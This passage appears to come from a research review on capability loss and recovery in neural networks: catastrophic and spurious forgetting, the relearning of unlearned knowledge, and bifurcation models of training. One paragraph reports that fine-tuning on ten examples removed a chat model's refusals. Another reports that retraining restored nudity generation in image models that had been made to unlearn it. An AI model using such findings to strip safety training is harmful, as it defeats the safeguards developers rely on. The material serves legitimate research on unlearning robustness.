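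Real models' guesses may be less random than that. Harmon and colleagues believe INTELLECT-2 barely differs from the model its developers started with, yet it lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. These changes give a rough idea of the noise for a strong model with 32 billion weights. The noise is probably greater for weaker models, because more of their answers are uncertain.

If a model's ability hasn't changed, noise produces about as many gains as losses. The liberal arts results in the table could therefore be largely noise, but the culture results can't be, because they show ten times as many losses as gains. After extra training on code, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights lost 7.6% of questions and gained 6.2%. It may have forgotten and relearned a lot, or it may have changed little and answered some questions inconsistently.

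Even a lopsided result doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. The culture category has only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The original Llama model's prompt also included worked examples, while the retrained model's did not. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside programs, where the scoring software had trouble extracting them, and that examples in the prompt greatly reduced the apparent forgetting.

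The amount of loss varied widely between training methods. A Llama model trained heavily on mathematics lost the ability to answer 28.8% of questions and gained it for 4.2%, while two models with 32 billion weights trained on a small set of reasoning examples lost about 3%. In most of the comparisons, larger models lost less. Each comparison tested a model only before and after a whole stage of training, so the results show how much was lost but not how quickly.

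### Solved at one checkpoint, failed at the last

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked inside the training stage. They trained three Qwen models on about 4,000 mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on correct solutions, and saved eight checkpoints of each run. Many problems that an earlier checkpoint had solved were beyond the final one. Li and colleagues call this temporal forgetting and measure it as

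share of questions that any checkpoint answered correctly − share that the final checkpoint answered correctly

For example, a model with 7 billion weights solved 73.8% of a set of 500 mathematics problems at the end of its reinforcement learning. But 89.6% of the problems had been solved by at least one checkpoint, so the measure is the difference, 15.8%. On the three larger benchmarks, the results ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. These are percentages of all questions, although the paper's abstract describes them as percentages of the questions the final model got wrong.

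The highest temporal forgetting score that Li and colleagues report, 56.1%, comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The model's final accuracy was 25.3%, about what guessing would achieve. Eight checkpoints that guessed independently would together answer 90% of the questions correctly at least once, while the final one would get 25% right. Pure guessing would therefore produce a score of 65%, so the reported 56.1% is no evidence that the model forgot anything.

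Lucky guesses are rare on problems that require a written answer, but the measure is still sensitive to instability. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of solving a certain problem at every one of eight checkpoints. The probability that the problem counts as forgotten is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^7)

This comes to 47% if p is 0.1 and 50% if p is 0.5, even if ability doesn't change. More checkpoints would raise it. Li and colleagues always used each model's most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling. But a tiny change in the weights can alter one early token and lead to a different solution.

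A further experiment suggests that some of the loss is real. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from the final checkpoint of one model, then another 64 spread evenly over all eight checkpoints. They counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. Spreading the answers over the checkpoints raised the share of solved problems by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by more than 13 points and more than 4 points on two similar sets. Spreading them would make no difference if every checkpoint had the same chance of solving a given problem, so some earlier checkpoints must have had a better chance on certain problems than the final one did.

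AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 19 percentage points is about six problems. Each checkpoint contributed eight attempts, and a single success counted as solving the problem. The models may therefore have lost a slim chance of solving these problems rather than a dependable skill. To show the loss of a dependable skill, one would compare a model's success rate on the same problem at two checkpoints, with many attempts at each. A fall from 60% to 5%, with 64 attempts at each checkpoint, would be far too large to be chance.

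A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems while steadily improving overall. On a set of olympiad problems, the fine-tuned model OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6%, compared with 42.5% for the original model. It solved an additional 23.3% of all the problems, but failed another 9.2% that the original model had solved.

### When loss is abrupt and when it is gradual

Models lose capabilities fastest immediately after a switch to very different data, when the gradient from the new data is large and nothing counteracts it. Split-MNIST without replay is the extreme case. The loss is smaller or slower when the tasks are similar or the model repeatedly practises the old one. Replay may barely slow the initial drop, but it mainly helps accuracy recover over the rest of the new task.

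Capabilities can fade much more slowly when the training data don't change. In the in-context learning experiments, the ability took hundreds of thousands of steps to fade because the network gained only a slight advantage by replacing it. By contrast, a switch to new data immediately creates a large error for training to correct.

How fast language models lose capabilities is still mostly unmeasured. Li and colleagues had eight checkpoints per run, so they could place a change only within about an eighth of the training. Nobody in these studies tested a language model after every update at the start of a new training stage, when the image classifiers and the pole-balancing networks had their sharpest drops.

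## How lost capabilities return

A language model can lose almost all its accuracy on a task within 150 training steps and still have the knowledge the task requires. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they continued training on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps.

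To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, so this extra training could only restore the model's way of answering, not supply missing facts. The checkpoint from step 150 recovered to nearly 100%, and the one from the end of the new task to 96%. Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance when the knowledge is still stored in the weights.

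### A few examples or a different prompt

Sometimes very little training is enough to restore a lost behaviour. Zheng and colleagues started with a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a test set. Fine-tuning on ten examples reduced its refusal rate to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals raised it again to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the biographies provide, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model might learn from ten examples without earlier safety training. The test requests were also all harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

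Changing the prompt can restore a lost ability without further training. Kotha and colleagues (2024) suggested that fine-tuning biases a model towards its newest abilities and leaves the older ones in place, but they tested this mainly on small transformers and artificial data. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in models with up to 13 billion weights that had learned a series of language tasks. When they asked one of these models whether one sentence followed from another, it answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task.

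Sun and colleagues first gave the models the opening of a correct explanation and let them continue. The largest model needed up to 40% of the explanation to regain its earlier accuracy, and the smallest needed 80%. But they found that anything beyond the first 20% could give away part of the solution. So they used a computer search to find meaningless text that led the model back to the right answer when added to the prompt. This worked for over 90% of sampled questions that the models had once answered correctly but now got wrong.

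The 90% figure probably overstates how much the models retained. The search ran separately for each question and targeted the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation. On a task with only two or three possible answers, it might produce the right one even from a model that had never learned the task. Running the same search on such a model would show how much of the 90% reflects retained ability.

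Researchers disagree about what the new training disrupts. Zheng and colleagues found that its first 150 steps mostly reversed the weight changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions, and that the layers nearest the input played a large part. Keeping those layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the first few tokens of each answer, where errors can make the rest of the answer wrong. Either account could explain why a little retraining helps, but an ability can also return without retraining on the old task.

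### Forgetting that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 fictional people, A and B. For each attribute, such as home town, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's came from the other half. Once the model had learned all the facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers came from group B's half.

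In a transformer with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of group A fell from about 100% to 53% by step 30. It returned to 93% as the model learned the new facts, even though group A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined to 75%. Recall of group B barely changed during the initial drop. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot slowly and steadily, and still recalled 94% of the old facts after 1,000 steps.

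To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal model that treats each fact as a key and a value. The key represents the question, such as a person's name and the attribute asked about, and the value is the answer. All keys have a part in common, because questions about different people are phrased alike:

key of a fact = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part

Both parts have length 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. One layer of weights turns the key into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The network then normalizes the hidden state, rescaling it to a fixed length, and a second layer of weights turns the result into a score for every possible answer.

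When training corrects the network on a new fact, it also moves the hidden state of every other fact, in proportion to how much their keys overlap. The individual parts of two keys hardly overlap, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. For an old fact, this gives

rate of change of the hidden state ≈ −α × average error of the new facts

where "error" means the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old hidden states move together.

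The average error is large at first because all the new answers lie in group B's half, while the model still spreads its predictions over both halves. Every new fact therefore pushes the model towards that half. If the new answers come from both halves, most of the pushes cancel out.

An invented example shows how the shift hides facts without erasing them. Suppose the right answer to a question about group A is Lisbon, which scores 8. The other answers in group A's half score at most 4, and the best answer in group B's half scores 3. If the shift adds 6 to every answer in group B's half, that wrong answer scores 9 and beats Lisbon. Lisbon still has the highest score in group A's half, and it wins overall again once the shift falls below 5.

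The simulations showed the same pattern. At the lowest point, the minimal model answered only 17% of the questions about group A correctly, but on 93% of them it still ranked the right answer first within group A's half.

The collapse comes early because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns the individual facts. The common part of their errors enters every hidden state with a weight of α, while a fact's own error enters its own hidden state with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the common part had 64 times the weight.

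### What brings the facts back

Normalization keeps the length of the hidden state fixed, so a larger common shift shrinks the part that identifies an individual fact. A shift at right angles to that part shrinks it to 71% of its former length if the two are equally long, and to 32% if the shift is three times as long.

Palit and colleagues derive how the length of the shift, s, changes during training:

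rate of change of s ∝ σ × (σ × M₁ − s × M₂) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here σ is the length of the individual part. M₁ measures how much the direction of the shift favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and M₂ measures the same for the individual parts.

1. At the start, the shift helps the model choose the right half, so M₁ is positive. The individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, so M₂ is negative. Both terms make the shift grow.
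2. Once the model predicts answers from the right half, M₁ falls to nearly zero. The shift keeps growing because it suppresses the misleading individual parts.
3. As the model learns the individual new facts, M₂ becomes positive. The shift now suppresses useful information, so training reduces it. This also uncovers the old facts.

Removing any of the three ingredients changed the result. As the keys had less in common, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting was left. When the new answers came from both halves, forgetting was also gradual. Without normalization, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

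The recovery is incomplete partly because the force that reduces the shift fades as the model learns the new facts. The second layer also keeps a bias towards group B's half. Each old fact also drifts separately, and nothing in the equations reverses this drift. Palit and colleagues tested the effect of removing the part of the weight change that acts on the shared part of the keys. At the lowest point, this edit raised recall from 17% to 100%, but after about 1,000 steps it raised recall from 55% to only 91%.

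When the researchers blocked the common shift at every training step, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but it still gradually declined. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of those facts, compared with 51% under ordinary training.

### The same pattern in transformers

A transformer without feed-forward layers collapsed further, to 12%, though it still ranked the right answer first within its half for 86% of the old facts. Palit and colleagues averaged the change in answer scores over all old facts about the same attribute, then subtracted this average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which is strong evidence that a shared shift caused the collapse, at least on data designed to produce one.

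The recovery also began when the theory predicts. Changing the learning rate and the number of examples per step moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then each time. With 125 new people instead of 500, the lowest point came when the model had learned 89% of them, so the 36% to 44% range isn't a general threshold.

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and tracked 422 facts it might already know. In one run, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. In another, they were about real products and their manufacturers. The model recalled 87% of the old facts before fine-tuning. The table also shows recall after the researchers removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix:

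| New facts | Step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In the run with invented people, the model still stored many of the facts it could no longer recall. But by step 400, continued training had restored only 10 of the 59 percentage points lost, though recall may have been higher in between. Removing the direction also reduced recall of the facts about invented people from 90% to 40% by step 400.

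In the run with real products, the old facts never recovered on their own. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training doesn't undo it. If so, the shared patterns that help a model learn new facts quickly may also keep old ones hidden. However, the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

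### Recovery before a document returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found another kind of recovery without retraining on the lost material. They fine-tuned a billion-weight Pythia model on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten training steps per article, then repeated the series four times in the same order.

The loss on the first article rose while the model trained on the others. But in the second round, it peaked around the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. It didn't occur when they shuffled the other articles in each round.

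They measure its strength as

recovery score = (highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous training on it)

For example, if the loss on an article is 1.0 after training, rises to 3.0, and then falls to 2.0 before the article returns, the score is 0.5.

The effect was much stronger in a model with 410 million weights than in one with 160 million, and it generally grew with size up to 2.8 billion, the largest model tested. It also occurred in models trained from random weights, provided they had at least eight layers and were wide enough. Anything that helped the model fit each article, such as more training steps or shorter texts, strengthened the recovery, while varying the text slightly between rounds weakened it. Some image models also showed the effect.

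The model never saw two articles together, so it couldn't have learned their order from reading them in sequence. Yang and colleagues found early evidence that it comes to represent neighbouring articles similarly, so training on one also helps with the next. Training on an article helped almost as much with the previous one as with the next one, which suggests that the model learns which articles are neighbours more than it learns which one comes next.

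Unlike Palit and colleagues' model, this one had trained on the lost material in every earlier round. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so anticipatory recovery is unlikely to matter much in ordinary pretraining. But it shows that a model's performance on a text can improve before the model trains on that text again, even if the texts in between are unrelated.

### Relearning as a test of deletion

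Unlearning means removing particular knowledge, such as private data, from a trained model without retraining from scratch. To check whether the knowledge is gone, researchers train the model further and measure how much comes back.

The extra training should not contain the answers being tested, or the model could simply learn them again. Even then, it might work them out from related facts. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, therefore give the same extra training to a reference model that never saw the deleted facts:

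excess return = rise in the unlearned model's score − rise in the reference model's score

One experiment tested unlearning on knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and other things as lists of numbers and use them to rank possible facts. Unlearning pushed the deleted facts almost as far down the ranking as they were in a reference model. Ordinary training on other facts then undid the deletion. The unlearned model's gain on the deleted facts exceeded the reference model's gain by about as much as unlearning had removed.

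Language models can also regain much of what they lose. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several common unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining, using settings that preserved the models' other abilities. In every case, further training restored at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

For the speed of the return, the clearest figures come from networks with just two layers. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained such networks to recognise several logical rules, then erased one rule in three ways. Gradient ascent raises the loss on examples of the rule. A task vector is the weight change that would strengthen the rule, and the researchers subtracted it from the weights. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first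 on examples that don't involve the rule. The table shows the median number of passes through the new training data before the network again recognised 80% of the examples that satisfied the erased rule:

| Method of erasure | Training on the erased rule | Training on all rules | Training on other rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
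| Distillation | 17 | none recovered | none recovered |

"Never" here means not within 60 passes. The distilled network hadn't trained on the erased rule, so it can roughly stand in for a network learning the rule for the first time. Ebbinghaus's formula then gives savings of (17 − 7)/17, or 59%, after gradient ascent and 41% after the task vector. By this measure, both methods left much of the learning in place.

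### Why unrelated text can restore an answer

Kodama and colleagues also examined how the weights moved during recovery. They compared each change with the line between the weights before and after erasure, and calculated

parallel fraction = length of the movement along that line / total length of the movement

The measure averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, even when the network trained only on other rules. For rules with four variables, random movement would average about 0.42. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further away, but the rule's return suggests they moved back.

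In knowledge-graph embeddings, deleted facts can return because they share parts with other facts. To erase a fact about a person, an unlearning method changes the numbers that represent that person, which also damages true facts about them. Further training repairs these facts by moving the numbers back, which also restores the deleted fact.

Language models can also connect facts through similar wording. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then trained it either on other questions about those ten authors or on similarly worded questions about the names of different authors.

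With all three unlearning methods tested, training on similarly worded questions about other authors restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. For example, after the model unlearned the names through 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the similarly worded questions brought them back within a few updates. Training on questions about the same authors restored none, even though many of those questions contained the unlearned names.

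Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the standard phrases in an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss on the standard phrases more than the loss on the names. Training on other authors restored the phrases, and the names then returned too. The phrases resemble the shared part of the keys in Palit and colleagues' model, because changing them affects many answers at once.

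In an earlier benchmark, training on text about the same topic restored the most knowledge. But the datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and compared their best results, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

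### When little comes back

Yoon and colleagues prevented the names from returning by varying the wording of the unlearning questions. After 50 steps of unlearning with varied questions, further training on similarly worded text restored no names. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors. The names therefore returned quickly in the first experiment partly because the unlearning data was repetitive.

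In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) also edited embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens when they enter the model, and this reduced how much erased knowledge returned. They erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. After relearning, the model answered 35% of four-option questions about an erased concept correctly, compared with 70–76% after earlier methods and 25% for guessing. The method also damaged related knowledge. Accuracy on similar topics was 76%, compared with 91% for a version that only added random noise to the same embeddings.

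Distillation can also reduce the return of lost capabilities, as it did in Kodama and colleagues' two-layer networks. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies it to language and arithmetic by training a new network from random weights to imitate one that has stopped showing the unwanted knowledge. It measures the new network against a model trained on filtered data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a different unlearning method that resists relearning better than three common ones, but less well than retraining without the unwanted data.

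A weak return can also mean that unlearning has damaged the whole model. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) tested image generators that other researchers' methods had trained not to produce nudity, using prompts that had led the original model to produce it. After one method, 20% of the images still showed nudity, and retraining on a few images raised this to 68%. After a second method, the rate was 0% both before and after retraining, but the model's images had become far less realistic in general. A third method gave better evidence of precise removal, because the rate rose only from 9% to 25% and the model's images before retraining were almost as realistic as the original's.

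### How the three speeds compare

The table compares first learning, loss and return in three experiments. The row for Palit and colleagues is for the transformer without feed-forward layers:

| Experiment | First learning | Loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, questions about fictional people | 142,500 steps, including pretraining | 150 steps | one pass through half of the old questions |
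| Palit and colleagues, facts about group A | 16,000 steps | about 50 steps | within about 150 further steps, partial |
| Yang and colleagues, one news article | 10 steps | about 600 steps | about 400 steps, partial, before retraining on it |

In Palit and colleagues' experiment, first learning the capability took about 320 times as many steps as losing it. The peak learning rate was also 13 times higher during pretraining, so the difference is even greater than the step counts alone show. The model first had to store thousands of separate facts, but a single shared shift was enough to hide many of them, and reversing that shift was enough to bring many back.

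The order of speeds is different for the news articles. The model learned one article in only ten steps and forgot it gradually while training on dozens of others. Relearning is therefore not always faster than first learning, and forgetting is not always faster than either.

The experiments suggest that the speed and extent of a return depend on several conditions:

- **Whether the loss is shared or specific to each fact.** Reversing one common shift can restore many facts, but facts that have eroded separately need separate repair. In Palit and colleagues' minimal model, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.
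- **Whether the new task still benefits from the change.** Training reversed the shift when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when the same shift kept helping the model predict the answers.
- **What the later training data have in common with the lost material.** Similar wording, shared entities or a familiar order can restore knowledge that the new data don't contain.
- **How much of the old structure remains in the weights.** Gradient ascent left the weights for the erased rule pointing in almost the same direction as before, and the rule returned quickly. In the distilled networks they were almost unrelated to the original weights, and the rule returned only with training on that rule alone.
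- **The size of the model.** Anticipatory recovery was weak at 160 million weights and clear at 410 million, so a test on a small model may miss a return that would occur in a larger one.

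## Why a small change in weights can have a sudden effect

A single training step changes each weight very little, yet some of the abilities described so far appeared, vanished or returned within a few hundred steps. One explanation comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where a slow change in one quantity can create or destroy a stable state of another. Mathematicians call the creation or destruction of such a state a bifurcation.

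When a marble rests in a small dent on a board, tilting the board by one degree makes the dent shallower but hardly moves the marble. After enough tilting, one more degree leaves the dent too shallow to hold the marble, and it rolls to the bottom.

### The plateau before the jump

The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = r + x²

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, and r is a parameter, like the tilt of the board. If r is −0.01, x stops changing at two points, −0.1 and 0.1. A state near −0.1 returns to it, so that point is stable, while a state near 0.1 moves away. As r rises, the two points approach each other, merge at r = 0, and then disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

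Just above the threshold, x still moves very slowly near zero, where the resting points used to be. The time it takes to pass from far below zero to far above is

passage time ≈ π / √r

This gives 31 time units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001. In the slower case, x spends 294 of the 314 units between −0.1 and 0.1, then grows without bound within another 10. An observer would see a long plateau and then a fast change, although r stayed the same. The slow region is called a ghost because it is left over from resting points that no longer exist.

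Applying this to a neural network means choosing what to treat as the state and what to treat as the parameter r. If the state is the network's activity while it processes an input, the weights set r, and the plateau lasts for part of one input. If the state is the weights themselves, r is something the developer controls, such as the strength of weight decay, and the plateau lasts for many training steps. The equations are the same in both cases, but they lead to different predictions about training.

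### Ghosts in recurrent networks

*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) studied recurrent networks, in which the activity at each moment feeds into the next. One task was to output 0 for a time T and then 1 until time 2T. A network can do this with a ghost. Its activity moves gradually through the slow region, and its output switches to 1 when the activity leaves.

In the one-parameter version of this task, x starts at zero, so escape takes half the full passage time, π/(2√r). The ideal value of r is therefore π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025 for a delay of 100. As long as the output switches on before the trial ends,

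loss = |T − π/(2√r)|

When r is ten times too large, a small change in r hardly affects the switching time. Near the ideal value, the gradient is about 32 times as large. If training follows this gradient in small steps, the loss starts at 68% of its maximum, is still at 50% after nine-tenths of the steps needed to reach the ideal value, and falls to zero in the last tenth. Because r stays positive throughout, no bifurcation occurs, and the sudden gain comes from a ghost alone.

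The same steep gradient can destroy the ability. If one update overshoots and pushes r below a quarter of its ideal value, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial. Small changes to r then no longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Longer delays make this more likely. When the loss is averaged over time, doubling the delay cuts the highest safe learning rate by a factor of 16.

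Dinc and colleagues tested these predictions on networks of 100 neurons, starting with connections simple enough for a single number to describe the activity. At a low learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly as a ghost formed, but the number of resting points didn't change. At a higher rate, a saddle-node bifurcation created a new stable state in which the output stayed at 0, and the network stopped learning.

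In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 such networks for 6,000 epochs. At some point 74 learned the task, but 48 ended up stuck, so at least 22 must have learned it and then lost it. The researchers then made the stuck networks' outputs less confident, so that a small change in activity again produced a small change in the output. This restored a usable gradient, and the networks relearned the task.

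Harder tasks involved both mechanisms. One network had to remember which of two cues it had received and respond after a delay. Its loss dropped suddenly twice. At the first drop, a bifurcation created a stable state for each response, but the network answered too early. At the second, two ghosts formed and delayed the answers. Networks without the restriction on their connections also formed ghosts and could get stuck, although on the simple delay task they tolerated learning rates nearly 100 times as high.

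Dinc and colleagues leave open whether ghosts explain sudden learning in other architectures. An ordinary transformer computes next-token probabilities in a fixed number of layers, rather than running until its activity settles. For a given prompt, those probabilities vary continuously with the weights. They can change very steeply without any resting point of the activity appearing or vanishing.

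### Memories that vanish and come back

In a Hopfield network, every neuron connects to every other, and a memory is a stable state of the network. When the network receives part of a stored pattern, its activity settles into the complete one. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) followed such memories through training in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*. The learning rule strengthened connections between neurons that were active together. To see which memories existed at a given moment, the researchers froze the weights, removed the input and searched for the stable states.

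The paper's smallest network had three neurons and learned three patterns, each shown for 12 time units in a repeating cycle. At first its only stable state was zero activity, so it had no memories. Two potential memories appeared at about time 48, vanished at about 52 and returned in different places at about 79. The training patterns stayed the same throughout, but each pulled the weights in a different direction, so the weights zigzagged across the boundary between having memories and having none. Tests at the end of each 36-unit cycle would have found no memories at 36 or 72 and two at 108, missing the first gain and the loss.

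A network with 81 neurons and 3,240 weights showed similar events while learning six random patterns. Saddle-node bifurcations created pairs of stable states at about times 23, 36 and 522, and destroyed a pair at about 509. At time 500 the fifth pattern had its own memory, but by time 2,000 it shared one with three other patterns. When training on these patterns ended at time 6,000, several had separate memories again, although some of the weights had changed only slightly since time 2,000. About 65 time units after training switched to six new patterns, one of the old memories vanished in a saddle-node bifurcation.

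Essex and colleagues conclude that forgetting during one task and catastrophic forgetting after a switch to another task have the same cause in this network. They have direct evidence of the cause after a switch. For forgetting during a single task, they mapped the full boundary only in the three-neuron network. They infer from the zigzagging weights that the larger network also crosses the same boundaries in both directions. They leave deep networks to future work.

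If a memory is lost this way, the weights may still be very close to values that support it. A small change in the right direction could then restore the memory, which would fit the fast relearning seen in many language-model experiments. Crossing the boundary at a different point can also produce a different memory, as it did in the three-neuron network.

### Easier to keep than to gain

A slightly longer equation has two stable states over a range of conditions:

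dx/dt = h + x − x³

Suppose h measures how strongly the training conditions favour an ability, and x is negative without the ability and positive with it. If h rises slowly from a low value, x stays in the lower state until h exceeds 0.385. The lower state then vanishes, and x jumps from about −0.58 to 1.15. If h then falls, x stays in the upper state until h drops below −0.385. At h = 0, x can therefore rest at either −1 or 1 depending on its history, which is called hysteresis.

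The equation predicts that gaining an ability takes better conditions than keeping it. It also predicts that once the ability is lost, restoring the conditions that used to maintain it won't bring it back. Ungrokking fits the first prediction, since grokked networks needed less data to keep the ability than new networks needed to gain it. But their final accuracy fell smoothly as the dataset shrank, while the equation predicts a sudden drop.

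Experiments with penalties on large weights come closer to the equation. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks first trained under a weak penalty kept their accuracy at penalties too strong for many new networks to reach it. Near the threshold, only some new networks learned. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025) gradually raised the penalty on networks that recognised handwritten digits, retraining them fully at each value. They saw five main jumps in error, each tied to the networks losing the ability to recognise particular digits. The jumps were abrupt as the penalty rose, but the graphs don't show how many training steps each one took.

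Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how long a network takes to regain what it lost. They used three-layer networks without any nonlinear step, which makes the stable states easier to calculate. The data contained a stronger and a weaker pattern. All networks trained with the same penalty but had different histories:

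| Starting point | Time to learn both patterns |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 10 epochs |
| Had lost the weaker pattern under a stronger penalty | about 5,500 epochs, then a jump |
| Had lost both patterns under a stronger penalty | more than 10,000 epochs, in two stages |

Relearning the weaker pattern took about 550 times as long as learning both from scratch. This is the reverse of Ebbinghaus's savings effect, in which relearning is faster than first learning. The strong penalty had shrunk the weights for that pattern to almost nothing in every layer. Each layer's gradient depends on the weights in the other two, so the gradients were too small to rebuild them quickly.

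The network eventually escapes because training on random batches adds noise, which occasionally pushes the weights over the barrier between the two states. According to the theory,

ln(waiting time) = constant + barrier × batch size / (c × learning rate)

where c reflects how much the gradient varies between examples. A slightly lower learning rate can therefore make the wait much longer. Average waiting times at five learning rates fitted this formula closely. But the barrier estimated from them was 0.15, about 50 times the calculated minimum. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the network's 170 dimensions.

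The paper also gives two different values for the penalty in the comparison: 0.32 in the text and 0.03 under the graph. According to the loss formula in its appendix, learning the weaker pattern lowers the total loss only when the penalty is below about 0.29, so 0.03 would fit the explanation better.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that in linear networks with more than two hidden layers, the state without a given pattern always remains a local minimum under such a penalty. Gaining and losing a pattern therefore differ even more than in the equation for h. A strong enough penalty always destroys the learned state, but weakening the penalty never removes the unlearned state, so a network that has settled there needs noise to leave it.

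### Is it a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the collective behaviour of a large system, such as water boiling. In a first-order transition, a property jumps and two states can coexist, which often causes hysteresis. In a continuous transition, the property changes without a jump, but fluctuations grow near the threshold. Barez and colleagues use the term more broadly for qualitative changes in a network, and point out that an ability may appear suddenly while its mechanism develops gradually.

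The evidence from small language models is weak. When Hong and Hong trained a model on Shakespeare, several statistics of its output changed together between steps 230 and 250 with all five seeds, while the loss stayed smooth. The variety of incorrect words peaked at around the same time, which Hong and Hong interpret as the model crossing a barrier. A simpler explanation is that a model starting to write longer words will at first produce many new misspellings. All the statistics also come from the same generated text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hong and Hong leave tests for hysteresis and for the effect of model size to future work.

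Researchers have studied grokking much more closely but disagree about what kind of change it is. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive a first-order transition from a theory of how two-layer networks learn internal representations. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a rival account by Zhang and colleagues, who compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. They found far more weight settings that generalise than settings that only memorise, and no bottleneck between the two, so a network could take a long time to generalise without crossing a barrier. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) argues that a delay followed by a sharp change doesn't by itself identify the type of transition.

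Differences between seeds don't settle the question either. The two clusters of networks that Zhao and colleagues found resemble two coexisting states, but the share of networks in each cluster changed only gradually with size.

### Losses that don't fit

Several of the losses in earlier sections were too gradual for a simple bifurcation to explain. In-context learning faded over a period several times as long as the training that produced it. The collapse of grokked digit networks may have taken most of the training run. In the experiments with fictional people, the model kept slowly losing some old facts even after the researchers removed the shared shift that had hidden the others.

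Catastrophic forgetting is often fast enough to seem sudden, but its curve differs from that of a state passing a ghost, which changes slowly at first and then speeds up. Forgetting after a switch to new data is usually fastest at the start. This happens in the two-weight network used earlier, whose new loss is a smooth valley with no barrier. The data changes abruptly, and the weights then move downhill.

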